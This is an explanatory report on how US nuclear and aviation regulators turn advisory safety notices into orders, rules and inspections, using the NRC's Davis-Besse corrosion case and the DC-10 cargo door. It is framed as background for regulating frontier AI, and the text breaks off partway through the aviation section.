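# How advisory safety notices become binding standards and inspections, and whether that path suits frontier AI

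## What is an advisory safety notice, and what makes a requirement binding?

An advisory safety notice is a warning or recommendation that a regulator or manufacturer publishes about a hazard. Firms may ignore it without penalty. A binding requirement is a duty that a regulator can enforce by punishing or stopping breaches. It can come from an order to named firms, a rule for a whole industry or a statute. Regulators often respond to a new hazard with a notice first and may follow it with an order or rule, sometimes with inspections to check compliance. This has happened in nuclear power, aviation, gas storage, workplace safety and cybersecurity. Governments now have to decide whether the same path suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

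Congress created the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 to protect the public in the civilian use of nuclear material. The NRC is a good example of the range of instruments because it has a named document for almost every degree of firmness between a friendly warning and a shutdown.

### From information notice to statute

When the NRC writes to reactor operators as a group, it usually uses a generic communication, a document addressed to one or more classes of licence holders. The mildest type is the information notice, in which staff pass on recent operating experience, such as a fault at one plant that others may share. According to *Revisions to the Generic Communications Program* (1999), an information notice contains no requests and no new interpretation of the rules. The agency still expects operators to check whether the problem could arise at their own plant. In a regulatory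 issue summary, which goes slightly further, staff announce a technical or policy position, endorse a solution the industry has worked out, or invite volunteers for a pilot programme.

In a generic letter, NRC staff ask for information, an analysis, or an action at the plant. These matters are routine, so the NRC first publishes a draft for public comment in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The NRC can make the same requests in a bulletin when a matter is significant and very urgent. It issues bulletins without public comment and requires an answer under oath.

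The power to require that answer comes from 10 CFR 50.54(f), a section of the agency's regulations. (The CFR, or Code of Federal Regulations, is the collected rules of US federal agencies.) Under that section, a reactor operator must on request submit sworn written statements that help the Commission decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke its licence. The section doesn't require the operator to make repairs, so the operator can reply that it has not done what a bulletin recommends. But it must reply, and lying carries legal risk. The oath is mainly meant to make the signer more aware of the legal duty to tell the truth, according to the NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation*.

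The answers also help NRC staff decide whether a situation is serious enough for a stronger instrument, an order, according to the agency's *Final Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation*. Asking requires little procedure, since the commissioners agreed in 1990 that a demand for information alone need not come with a hearing (Chilk, 1990, *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*).

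An order brings a right to a hearing because it can change what the licence allows. Under the current regulation, the eCFR's *Orders*, the NRC can issue one over "potentially hazardous conditions" even if the firm has broken no rule. The recipient normally has 20 days to answer under oath and to demand a hearing. If public health or safety requires it, the NRC can make the order effective immediately. The firm may then argue that the order rests on suspicion or error, and NRC staff must persuade the presiding officer that they have adequate evidence. The order stays in force while the officer decides. A firm that consents to an order in writing gives up the hearing, and the order is just as binding.

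The NRC's backfit rule also restricts the changes it can force on a plant it has already licensed. The agency must show that the change would substantially increase safety at a justifiable cost, unless the plant needs the change to comply with existing requirements or to give the public adequate protection.

A rule applies to everyone in a class. The eCFR's *Fire protection*, for example, requires each holder of an operating licence to have a fire protection plan that names the positions responsible and describes how the plant would detect and put out a fire. It also lets operators follow the 2001 edition of a private body's fire standard instead of certain other provisions. The rule does this by citing the standard, which is called incorporation by reference.

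The rules and orders rest on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act. Under the U.S. Code, a licence can be revoked for violating the Act or the Commission's regulations. In cases of extreme importance to public health and safety, the Commission may enter a plant and operate it before the usual procedures are complete.

| Instrument | What it can compel | Public comment first? |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Nothing | No |
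| Regulatory issue summary | Nothing; any reply is voluntary | Sometimes |
| Generic letter | Usually nothing; a sworn answer if staff invoke section 50.54(f) | Yes |
| Bulletin | A sworn answer, but not the action it recommends | No |
| Order | Action by the firms it names | No, but the recipient can demand a hearing |
| Rule | Action by everyone in a class | Normally yes |
| Statute | Whatever the legislature enacts | Not applicable |

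The distinction is simpler in aviation, where a service bulletin is an aircraft manufacturer's notice recommending an inspection or a change, and an airworthiness directive is a legally enforceable Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule to correct an unsafe condition. Even a bulletin marked "Mandatory" is only advice for owners who fly under the general operating rules unless the FAA includes it in a directive, according to the FAA's *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner*.

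### Why an agency may not bind through a notice

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a US agency that wants to create a new duty for the public to publish its proposal, invite comments and consider them before the duty takes effect. The Act exempts general statements of policy and interpretations of existing law, which officials usually call guidance, from this procedure. The exemption makes sense only if guidance creates no duties, because an agency that could bind firms with a letter would have little reason to go through the public procedure.

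The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gives a test in its recommendation *Agency Guidance Through Policy Statements* (2017). A policy statement binds the public if failure to comply with it can be an "independent basis for action" against someone. By that test, the NRC may penalise an operator for having no fire protection plan, because a rule requires one. To penalise an operator that declined a suggestion in a bulletin, it would have to show that the operator had also broken a rule, an order or a licence condition. The NRC likewise says of its own documents that "only a rule or order can impose requirements."

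### The complaint of 1998

In practice, reactor operators did not feel free to decline. In June 1998 the Senate Committee on Appropriations, which helps set the NRC's budget, accused the agency of bypassing the legal procedure by imposing requirements informally. Its examples included "generic communications that reactor operators feel obligated to follow."

In its July 1998 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Programs and Nuclear Safety Regulatory Issues*, the NRC agreed with the "general thrust" of the criticism and said that its internal reviews now challenged the need for each generic communication. It also promised to supervise more closely the letters in which staff record an operator's commitments, so that staff would not press operators into doing more than the regulations required.

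When the NRC said this, both houses of Congress had passed bills that would cut its $488.6 million budget request by at least $17.8 million. The agency's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, wrote to Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the appropriations subcommittee, accepting that there was room for improvement and listing cuts already under way, including to reactor inspection (NRC, 1998).

Others worried that the agency did too little. The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, had criticised it in 1997 for intervening too late at plants whose performance was declining. Senator Joseph Lieberman said in a hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999), that he saw no reason to conclude that the NRC overregulated. He represented Connecticut, where all four reactors had been out of service, and said that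 people there had feared it regulated too little. This criticism is compatible with the complaint that the agency was too heavy-handed, because an agency can rely too much on informal letters and still be slow to use its formal powers.

Travers (1999), the NRC's executive director for operations, set out the reform for the commissioners in *Revisions to Generic Communication Program*. Until then the NRC could mark either a bulletin or a generic letter as urgent and skip public comment, and operators had trouble telling the two apart. Travers allowed only bulletins to be marked urgent. He also required staff to get senior approval before drafting a generic communication and to talk to the industry early.

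Travers limited the use of section 50.54(f) in generic letters to cases where staff had failed to get the information in other ways. The industry had complained that routine demands for sworn answers under the section created a false sense of urgency. Staff had cited it so often partly because the industry had earlier criticised them for not naming the regulation behind their requests, and Travers noted that he expected not to hear that criticism again. But the staff refused a request from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, that the NRC use the section only for information that operators already had.

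Travers's own account supports the complaint on one point. Because operators felt obliged to act on requests, staff were supposed to treat a requested action as a potential backfit under internal procedure, which calls for a cost-benefit analysis. But whenever staff had requested action, they had said that the plants needed it to comply with existing rules. Such cases were exempt from the analysis, so staff had done none. Travers proposed a simplified analysis for these cases in future.

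### Why firms follow advice they could refuse

In 1992, ACUS attributed this problem to agencies deliberately trying to bind people indirectly. By 2017 it thought that explanation inadequate. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, had interviewed 135 people across government, industry and non-governmental organisations for the study behind the new recommendation, and much of the pressure they described came from the structure of regulation.

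ACUS identified several situations in which a firm has little practical choice but to follow guidance. The firm may need the agency's approval for something essential. It may face repeated evaluation under rules too extensive to comply with perfectly, which makes a reputation for good faith very valuable. Or a formal dispute may cost so much, or risk so severe a penalty, that the firm will not test its rights. A reactor operator is plausibly in all of these situations at once, since it needs the NRC to renew its licence, sees inspectors regularly and can lose its licence. Interviews cannot show how often guidance binds in practice, but they do explain how it can bind without any bad faith.

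Officials have their own reasons to be rigid, because if an agency lets one firm depart from the guidance, competitors complain of unfair treatment and outsiders suspect favouritism. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that agencies state plainly in each guidance document that it is not binding, avoid mandatory language, and give firms a fair chance to argue for another lawful approach. It advised against a general duty to take public comments on guidance, because agencies short of staff might leave documents in draft indefinitely, and others might come to see guidance that had been through public comment as an adequate substitute for rules.

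The NRC soon had the same problem again. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its security staff wanted to reach operators quickly, so they created the safeguards advisory, which sat outside the reformed programme. *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, examined 65 security advisories from about the next three years. Forty of them did more than pass on information, and 14 percent contained what the auditors called apparent requirements. NRC staff objected that advisories could not impose requirements and that agency lawyers had reviewed them since at least 2003. The auditors replied that the security office could not produce a complete list of its advisories or show that lawyers had seen every one.

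The shortcut also weakened the NRC's ability to compel answers. Federal law requires an agency to display a control number when it requests information from ten or more firms, and nobody is obliged to answer a request without one. None of the safeguards advisories issued up to mid-May 2005 had a number. The auditors concluded that operators had a basis to ignore the requests, though some operators had probably thought they were mandatory.

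### What regulators gain by starting with advice, and what they lose

The obvious attraction of a generic communication is that it can be issued faster than a proposed rule with a comment period. Managers in the security office understood that even an ordinary generic communication took at least several months, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the programme could move much faster in an emergency. In late 1992, after a cancer patient died from causes that included a radiation overdose, the NRC issued a bulletin within 17 days, and one day after hearing of a second, related equipment failure.

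Advisory notices are also useful when evidence is thin. Early on, a regulator may know of one failure at one site but not how many other sites share the fault. It needs adequate evidence to defend an immediate order, and it may need to weigh costs against benefits before forcing a change on licensed plants. It can publish a warning without meeting either requirement, and it needs no new powers from the legislature. ACUS judged policy statements generally better than rules for dealing with uncertainty, as well as cheaper. Sometimes early talks with industry make even a notice unnecessary. Travers reported that after talks with NRC staff, the industry had taken up several issues itself and staff had dropped the notices they were planning.

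Firms do not always prefer voluntary measures. According to Travers, US utilities once disliked voluntary safety programmes because they could usually pass the cost of a formal requirement on to customers, but not the cost of measures they had chosen to take.

The main drawback of an advisory notice is that the regulator can't enforce it. If an operator declines the advice, the regulator has to start over with an order or a rule, as the NRC eventually did over cracked parts in reactor vessels. The people a regulation protects also lose out, because they can often comment on guidance only when the agency adopts it. ACUS warned that guidance can hurt them when an agency uses it to promise firms gentler treatment than the rule provides.

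A regulator that only advises may also fail to learn whether anyone acted. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the generic communications programme stopped tracking each document on the day it was issued. Follow-up then depended on each site's project manager, who could keep records by any method or not at all. The NRC had recently told its commissioners that generic communications were effective. Its staff had planned to examine six to ten documents from a list of 104 bulletins and generic letters, but they could not agree on which mattered most. They ended up checking two documents at 12 plants, and one of the two had never been on the list. Staff told the auditors that they had meant the exercise as a case study, and the agency's statistician said that even the original plan was too small to show whether the programme worked.

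## How did a warning about cracked reactor parts become an order and then a rule?

The NRC issued a rule on inspecting reactors for cracks that can cause acid corrosion nearly three decades after its first notices about the corrosion. In the meantime, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio developed the most serious safety problem at a US nuclear plant since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

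The cracks appear at the top of pressurised water reactors, of which 69 were operating in the United States in 2001. The steel vessel around the fuel has a lid, the vessel head, which at Davis-Besse was about 6 inches thick and 18 feet across. Tubes called nozzles pass through the head, most of them guiding the control rods that shut the reactor down. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. A lengthwise crack in a nozzle leaks some of this water, while a crack around the circumference can make the nozzle snap off, leaving a hole through which the coolant escapes. Leaked water can also corrode the head. It normally flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm, but acid that stays wet can corrode carbon steel quickly.

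### Two decades of notices

The NRC had known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979 and sent the industry several notices about it. In 1987 two operators found significant corrosion on their vessel heads, and an industry study concluded that concentrated boric acid could remove up to 4 inches of steel a year. At that rate it would get through a vessel head in less than two years. In March 1988 the NRC issued a generic letter asking operators to set up programmes to control the corrosion, and it wrote a procedure for inspecting those programmes.

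NRC staff visited Davis-Besse in 1990 and judged its programme acceptable. GAO records no further assessment until 1999, when the NRC learned that boric acid had corroded several bolts on a valve and cited the operator, FirstEnergy, for a violation. FirstEnergy promised improvements. NRC inspectors approved the improvements it had finished and its plans for the rest, but never returned to check that it had carried out those plans. In 2000 the NRC dropped the inspection procedure because inspectors had other priorities and had rarely used it.

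The NRC handled nozzle cracking in much the same way. The nozzles were made of alloy 600, a nickel alloy, and operators had reported leaks from parts made of it since 1986. The NRC issued an information notice in February 1990. The next year the operator of Bugey 3, a French reactor, found cracks in vessel head nozzles, and the NRC asked US industry groups for safety assessments. The groups argued that lengthwise cracks were not very dangerous, that cracks running around the nozzle were unlikely, and that staff on routine walk-through inspections would see leaked boric acid long before it weakened the head.

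In November 1993 the NRC largely agreed, but it reserved judgement on circumferential cracks and encouraged the industry to develop better systems for detecting small leaks. No operator had installed one by September 2002, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, which NRC staff wrote after the incident.

In April 1997 the NRC issued another generic letter, asking operators how they planned to monitor nozzle cracking. Industry groups answered for their members with a ranking of plants by how likely their nozzles were to crack. The NRC decided that existing inspections were sufficient. GAO found that the NRC had not checked whether FirstEnergy had plans for better nozzle inspections or was carrying them out.

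### Oconee and the bulletin of August 2001

On 18 February 2001, workers at the Oconee 3 reactor in South Carolina found small deposits of boric acid around nine of its 69 nozzles. While repairing two of the nozzles, they discovered cracks running about 165 degrees, or almost halfway, around them. Earlier ultrasonic tests had picked up signs of these cracks, but analysts had dismissed those signs as harmless surface flaws.

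The discovery undermined the 1993 reasoning. Circumferential cracks were evidently possible, and staff on a walk-through could easily miss the next one because each nozzle had left less than a cubic inch of residue. The NRC issued an information notice in April and, on 3 August, the bulletin *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), usually known as Bulletin 2001-01.

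The NRC sorted plants by how many more years of full-power operation each needed to match Oconee 3's exposure to heat over time. It considered plants within five years of that level highly susceptible, and those more than 30 years away needed no extra inspection. GAO counted seven highly susceptible reactors and five more with known cracks. The NRC wanted all twelve to have every nozzle thoroughly examined, and asked any operator not planning to do so by 31 December 2001 to justify the delay.

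As with other bulletins, the NRC required only a sworn answer from operators, in this case within 30 days. An operator that would not supply the information had to say what it proposed to do instead. In September the NRC also told its inspectors, in an instruction with the same title as the bulletin, to review what operators were doing in response.

Each plant's licence already prohibited any leakage through the boundary that holds the reactor's coolant, including leaks through cracked nozzles. An operator that found such a leak had to shut down within 36 hours. But the required inspection was not thorough enough to find one, because the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code that required it let inspectors look at the vessel head without removing the insulation that covered it. An operator could therefore pass every required inspection while violating its licence.

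Most operators did what the NRC recommended. Of the twelve, only the operators of Davis-Besse and Cook 2, a reactor in Michigan, would not commit to inspecting by the end of the year. The NRC accepted a short delay at Cook 2, which had already been shut down for about a month that autumn. By late November, operators had found cracks at nine of the ten plants in the susceptible group that they had recently inspected.

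### The order the NRC drafted and did not issue

FirstEnergy replied in September that it would inspect Davis-Besse in April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown it had already planned. NRC staff exchanged information with the company all autumn and began to draft an order. On 21 November the agency's executive director sent the commissioners the finished order, which staff intended to issue after five working days (Travers, 2001, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*).

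The case for the order was strong. Operators had found leaking and cracked nozzles at all six other plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox, which also designed Davis-Besse, and circumferential cracks at three of them. FirstEnergy relied on remote-camera inspections, but these had covered fewer nozzles each time: 65 of 69 in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. It had never inspected four of the nozzles. The company said boric acid from other leaks had hidden the nozzles it missed in the later inspections. NRC staff thought it "highly probable" that Davis-Besse was leaking and therefore violating its licence.

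The order would have required FirstEnergy to shut the plant by 31 December, examine every nozzle, and keep the plant shut until NRC staff accepted the results. The staff also had to explain why a plant that passed the compulsory ASME inspection was still unsafe. They argued that the inspection could not detect the cracking, so complying with the regulations no longer gave adequate protection.

The deadline was harder to defend. In *Meeting to Discuss Orders*, Burkhart (2001) sent NRC colleagues an earlier draft with a note in capital letters that the date had no technical basis. The note also said that staff needed to resolve why the plant could run until then if protection was inadequate. In the final text, the staff said they chose the date to get information promptly while giving operators time to plan. That reason was sensible for a recommendation, but it didn't explain why the plant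 could run safely in December and not in January.

At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order was with the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002, about six weeks earlier than planned. It also offered to run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke off. The NRC accepted within days.

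One NRC official later told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow any cracks in seven weeks. NRC staff did value FirstEnergy's promise of an operator for emergency cooling, but they learned after the decision that the company meant to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

The NRC's reasons for giving up the order are still unclear. GAO reported that the agency thought it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down and looking. NRC (2004) replied that its lawyers had not objected to the order and that a weak legal case was not the reason. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency had given up the order largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to settle it. The NRC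 had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision and did not send FirstEnergy its written reasons until a year later.

Ordering an operating plant to shut down would also have been very unusual. The NRC had done so only once in its 28 years, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

### The risk estimate behind the compromise

Some NRC officials said that they had accepted the February date largely because of a calculation of the added risk. Staff estimated the chance that a nozzle would crack and cause a serious loss of coolant at 0.02 a year, or 1 in 50. They then multiplied it by FirstEnergy's estimate of the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core, 0.0027, or about 1 in 370:

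0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500

The plant would run for only about seven more weeks, which the staff rounded to a tenth of a year. That gave an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 200,000.

GAO and the NRC disagreed about which result to use. Under its guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a licence change that raised the annual risk of core damage by 1 in 100,000 or more. GAO used the annual figure, which is more than five times that limit. The NRC objected that nobody had proposed running the plant for a whole year without an inspection. It said the seven weeks, averaged over a year, added only about 1 in 200,000, which was acceptable.

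The NRC was right that a short exposure carries less total risk than a long one. But GAO also cited separate NRC guidance on requests to relax a plant's operating limits, which suggests that an increase of more than 1 in 2 million is unacceptable. The NRC's own figure for the increase was ten times that. NRC officials told GAO that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants for short periods, but they had not recorded this reasoning when they made the decision.

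The calculation left out corrosion of the vessel head, which Davis-Besse turned out to have. Three nuclear engineering professors who advised GAO thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. The NRC said in its defence that it had understood FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head, and that the six similar plants had found only dry crystals and no corrosion. Those reasons made the omission understandable, but FirstEnergy had also told the agency that boric acid hid many of the nozzles.

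### The cavity

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February 2002 and found three cracked nozzles. As workers withdrew the machine they had used to repair one of them, the nozzle tipped over. They examined the metal around it and, on 5 March, found a hole about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid had eaten through the steel head down to its thin stainless steel lining. The lining was holding back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do, and it had bulged and begun to crack. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the workers found the hole by chance.

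If the lining had burst, coolant would have poured out of the reactor. If the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, but cautioned that this estimate was very uncertain. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including replacement electricity. GAO put the cost of an ordinary refuelling shutdown there at about $60 million.

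The corrosion had been going on for at least four years, so the compromise did not cause the cavity. The NRC pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same damage. The delay did expose the public to seven more weeks of risk that nobody had measured properly. But the earlier years matter more, because better inspections then could have caught the leak while the damage was small.

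### What the resident inspectors missed

The NRC had two inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse, and they knew of several warning signs. The first was that the plant had begun losing more coolant from unknown sources. The loss was no more than about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998, then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25. The limit was 1 gallon a minute, so NRC staff did not pursue the remaining increase. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle next to the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

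Boric acid was also spreading through the building around the reactor. GAO reported that FirstEnergy cleaned it off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which staff had seldom needed to do before. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. The filters also caught particles of rust. NRC inspectors noted this in 1999 and called it a "distraction to plant personnel".

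A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling shutdown he showed one resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would deal with the problem before restarting. The company did not finish cleaning the head, although its records indicated that it had.

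The inspectors had never learned what these signs could mean. Even the regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's work on the vessel head in 2000 did not know about the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid, although the agency issued only about six bulletins and generic letters a year on all subjects. The regional office was short of staff and concentrated on plants with worse reputations. Davis-Besse received the NRC's best safety rating, green, in every category from April 2000 until workers found the hole. After that April, inspectors could no longer include minor problems in their reports, so the reports stopped mentioning the leakage.

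The NRC accepted that it should have followed up some of these conditions, but said GAO had overlooked the agency's dependence on operators, who must by law give it complete and accurate information. An NRC task force had found FirstEnergy's answers to the 2001 bulletin inconsistent with what it later learned, and had said the agency might have found the damage a few months earlier if the answers had been correct. GAO responded that NRC staff had already known some of the facts and could have asked for others. That seems fair, since one of the resident inspectors said he reviewed every report of a problem at the plant.

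The NRC also rejected two of GAO's five recommendations. GAO wanted specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the NRC said its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of cases. GAO also wanted the NRC to assess each operator's safety culture, meaning how far its staff and managers put safety first. The NRC considered such judgements subjective and thought making them would draw it into managing the plants.

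### From order to rule

After the discovery, the NRC first issued another bulletin, Bulletin 2002-01, which asked operators to explain why they believed the whole coolant boundary at their plants, not just the nozzles, met the rules. On 11 February 2003 the NRC issued Order EA-03-009, which set interim inspection requirements for vessel heads at pressurised water reactors. Operators had to examine the heads more extensively whether or not they agreed, and the NRC gave its inspectors temporary instructions for overseeing the work. The agency revised the order on 20 February 2004.

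The permanent rule came on 10 September 2008, more than five and a half years after the order. The NRC added a paragraph to section 50.55a of its regulations, requiring operators to begin following an ASME document, Code Case N-729-1, by 31 December 2008. A code case supplements ASME's main code, and this one gave an alternative method for examining vessel heads. The NRC added its own conditions on how often operators must inspect, how much of the head they must cover and how they must prove that their ultrasonic testing works. With these conditions, it considered the code case equivalent to the order. Once an operator adopted the new method, the order no longer applied to it.

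This time the public could comment. NRC's *Industry Codes and Standards; Amended Requirements* (2008) records 23 letters and emails, containing about 87 comments, from individuals, utilities and industry organisations. The comments covered the whole package of changes to the codes, and the vessel head inspections were one part of that package.

| Date | Step | What was new for operators |
|---|---|---|
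| March 1988 | Generic letter on corrosion | A request to set up a control programme |
| April 1997 | Generic letter on nozzle cracking | A request to describe plans for monitoring cracks |
| August 2001 | Bulletin 2001-01 | A sworn answer within 30 days, with a recommendation to inspect the most susceptible plants by 31 December |
| 2002 | Bulletin 2002-01 | A request to justify the condition of the whole coolant boundary |
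| February 2003 | Order EA-03-009 | A duty to carry out more extensive inspections |
| September 2008 | Rule | A permanent duty to inspect, using an ASME method with NRC conditions |

The order that followed the bulletin changed the most for operators because it made better inspections compulsory. The rule kept roughly the same inspections but changed their legal basis by incorporating the ASME code case by reference.

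Relying on an outside document created extra work for the agency. In 2009 it had to amend the requirements for testing inspection equipment because it had followed a recommendation that contained a typing error (NRC, 2009). In 2017 it made another rule to replace the 2008 code case with a later version, N-729-4.

### What binding rules and better checks could have changed

French regulators had acted on similar evidence years earlier. At every refuelling shutdown, they required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles with more than a visual check. Operators that found signs of cracking had to inspect more often. Many decided it was cheaper to replace the vessel heads. Japanese operators replaced the heads they thought most likely to crack before any cracks had appeared.

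The NRC knew about the French cracks. In an internal memo of December 1994, staff accepted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but some analyses indicated that the head would stay sound for at least six to nine years. That was reassuring only if someone would notice the leak within that time. The task force's working notes, NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), record a remark that the NRC never asked the French why they were replacing the heads. French-style inspections at Davis-Besse would probably have found the cracks well before 2002, though neither GAO nor the NRC tested this.

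Some of the failures at Davis-Besse happened because the NRC had only given advice. In 1993 it encouraged operators to install better leak detection, and they did not. In 2001 it recommended an inspection date, and FirstEnergy declined. The agency then had to build a case for an order from scratch, and ended up bargaining with the company. A rule like the French one would have settled what FirstEnergy had to inspect and when.

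Other failures happened because nobody checked, and a binding requirement alone would not have prevented them. FirstEnergy had a corrosion programme, as the NRC had asked in 1988, but it worked badly. NRC staff judged it acceptable in 1990, did not confirm that the repairs promised in 1999 were made, and then abandoned the procedure for inspecting such programmes. FirstEnergy also broke a binding ban on leaks for years without anyone noticing. Even regular visits might have achieved little, because inspectors believed that boric acid on a hot vessel head would stay dry and harmless.

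After the incident the NRC trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and planned to reinspect operators' programmes for controlling it. GAO calculated that the new vessel head inspections and closer oversight of how operators fix problems would take at least 200 more inspection hours per reactor each year. The NRC's total inspection hours had fallen by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. By 2004 it had changed its plan to review operators' responses to earlier bulletins and letters, partly because it lacked the resources.

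## How does a manufacturer's bulletin become aviation law, and what happens when it does not?

The NRC had to build a new case each time it wanted to make its advice about cracked nozzles mandatory. In aviation this is routine. Manufacturers write service bulletins, and the FAA decides which ones address an unsafe condition and makes those mandatory through airworthiness directives. The process can be finished in a few days, but it has failed badly, for different reasons, with the DC-10 cargo door, the CFM56-7B fan blade and the Boeing 737 MAX.

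### From defect report to directive

The process starts with the manufacturer that holds the approval for a design. It must tell the FAA when it learns of a failure, malfunction or defect in something it made, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. It must also develop a design change to correct any unsafe condition and build that change into new products. Owners of existing aircraft usually learn what to do from a service bulletin.

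An FAA panel called the Corrective Action Review Board then considers whether the condition is unsafe enough to need a directive. Under section 39.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Poor maintenance of a single aircraft would not meet the second requirement, but a weak part in every aircraft of the type would.

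Once a directive applies, an operator breaks the law each time it flies an aircraft that does not comply, even if it has modified the part. But anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance, which can be another way of dealing with the unsafe condition or a different deadline, if it gives an acceptable level of safety. An operator normally sends its proposal to its assigned FAA inspector, who may add comments and passes it to the manager responsible for the directive. The operator can use the alternative only if the manager approves it. The FAA can therefore make one manufacturer's instructions binding on every affected operator while still allowing other repairs that are acceptably safe.

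The FAA can issue a directive at three speeds. Normally it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. If the condition poses an imminent danger, it can adopt a rule immediately and invite comments afterwards. It can also send an emergency directive straight to registered owners and operators. This directive takes effect as soon as the FAA issues it to them, and the FAA later publishes the text in the Federal Register and asks for comments.

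A directive often incorporates the bulletin's technical instructions by reference, which makes them binding. If a directive mentions a bulletin only as further information, the bulletin remains voluntary, according to the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Best Practices for Service Bulletins Related to Airworthiness Directives* (2011). If the two documents conflict, operators must follow the directive.

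A bulletin that may become law has to be precise. The FAA's guidance advises manufacturers to tell mechanics to check for at least one inch between wires, rather than to "make sure there is adequate clearance". It also introduced a label, "required for compliance", for the steps that directly correct the unsafe condition. Under the FAA's *Service Bulletins Related to Airworthiness Directives* (2014), operators need permission to change a labelled step, but they may change the others if they can still carry out the labelled steps and return the aircraft to service.

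The FAA must cite a particular edition of a bulletin and may not add "or later approved revision". So when a manufacturer improves its instructions, the old edition remains the law until the FAA approves the new one as an alternative or issues another directive.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The DC-10 was a wide-body airliner built by McDonnell Douglas. An electric motor closed the rear cargo door's latches around rollers on the door sill. A worker then pulled down a handle, which slid lock pins behind the latches and closed a small vent door. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to block the handle, leaving the vent door open so that the aircraft could not pressurise.

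On 30 May 1972 McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin recommending thicker wires for the latch motors, because three airlines had reported that the motors sometimes failed to work the latches. The company gave flight delays as the consequence. American Airlines had not made the change, and did not have to, when one of its DC-10s lost the door at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario, on 12 June. The sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold made the cabin floor above it collapse, which damaged the control cables running through the floor. The crew managed to land. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US transport accidents but cannot make rules.)

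The worker who closed the door had forced the handle down with his knee. Tests at McDonnell Douglas confirmed that about 120 pounds of force would close the handle without engaging the pins. The same force could bend the mechanism enough to turn off the cockpit warning light.

On 6 July the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a door that nobody could close in this way, and vents to relieve the pressure on the cabin floor. The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, replied the next day that operators were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and, within 300 hours, would make changes described in the manufacturer's bulletins. He added that complete venting might not be feasible.

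The FAA had drafted an emergency directive, but McDonnell Douglas proposed to run its own campaign instead, using bulletins it would label mandatory, and the FAA agreed. The agency later called this unprecedented for an urgent safety problem of such magnitude. It gave no reason for the decision, but its account described intense competition among McDonnell Douglas, Boeing and Lockheed in a market that many thought too small for all three.

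Many airlines made the changes voluntarily. On 3 March 1974, less than 21 months after Windsor, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed again and this time cut the cables to the tail. All 346 people on board died, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 TC-JAV, Sunday 3 March 1974*.

One of the bulletins had called for a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle closed. Investigators found no plate on the Turkish aircraft, although its records listed the plate as fitted by McDonnell Douglas. The lock pins were also badly adjusted, and nobody had looked through the small window that would have shown they were not in place.

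On 7 March, four days after the crash, the FAA issued a directive that made the bulletins compulsory. It amended the directive on 22 March to require a new locking system. In 1975 it ordered stronger floors on the DC-10, the Lockheed L-1011, the Boeing 747 and the Airbus A300.

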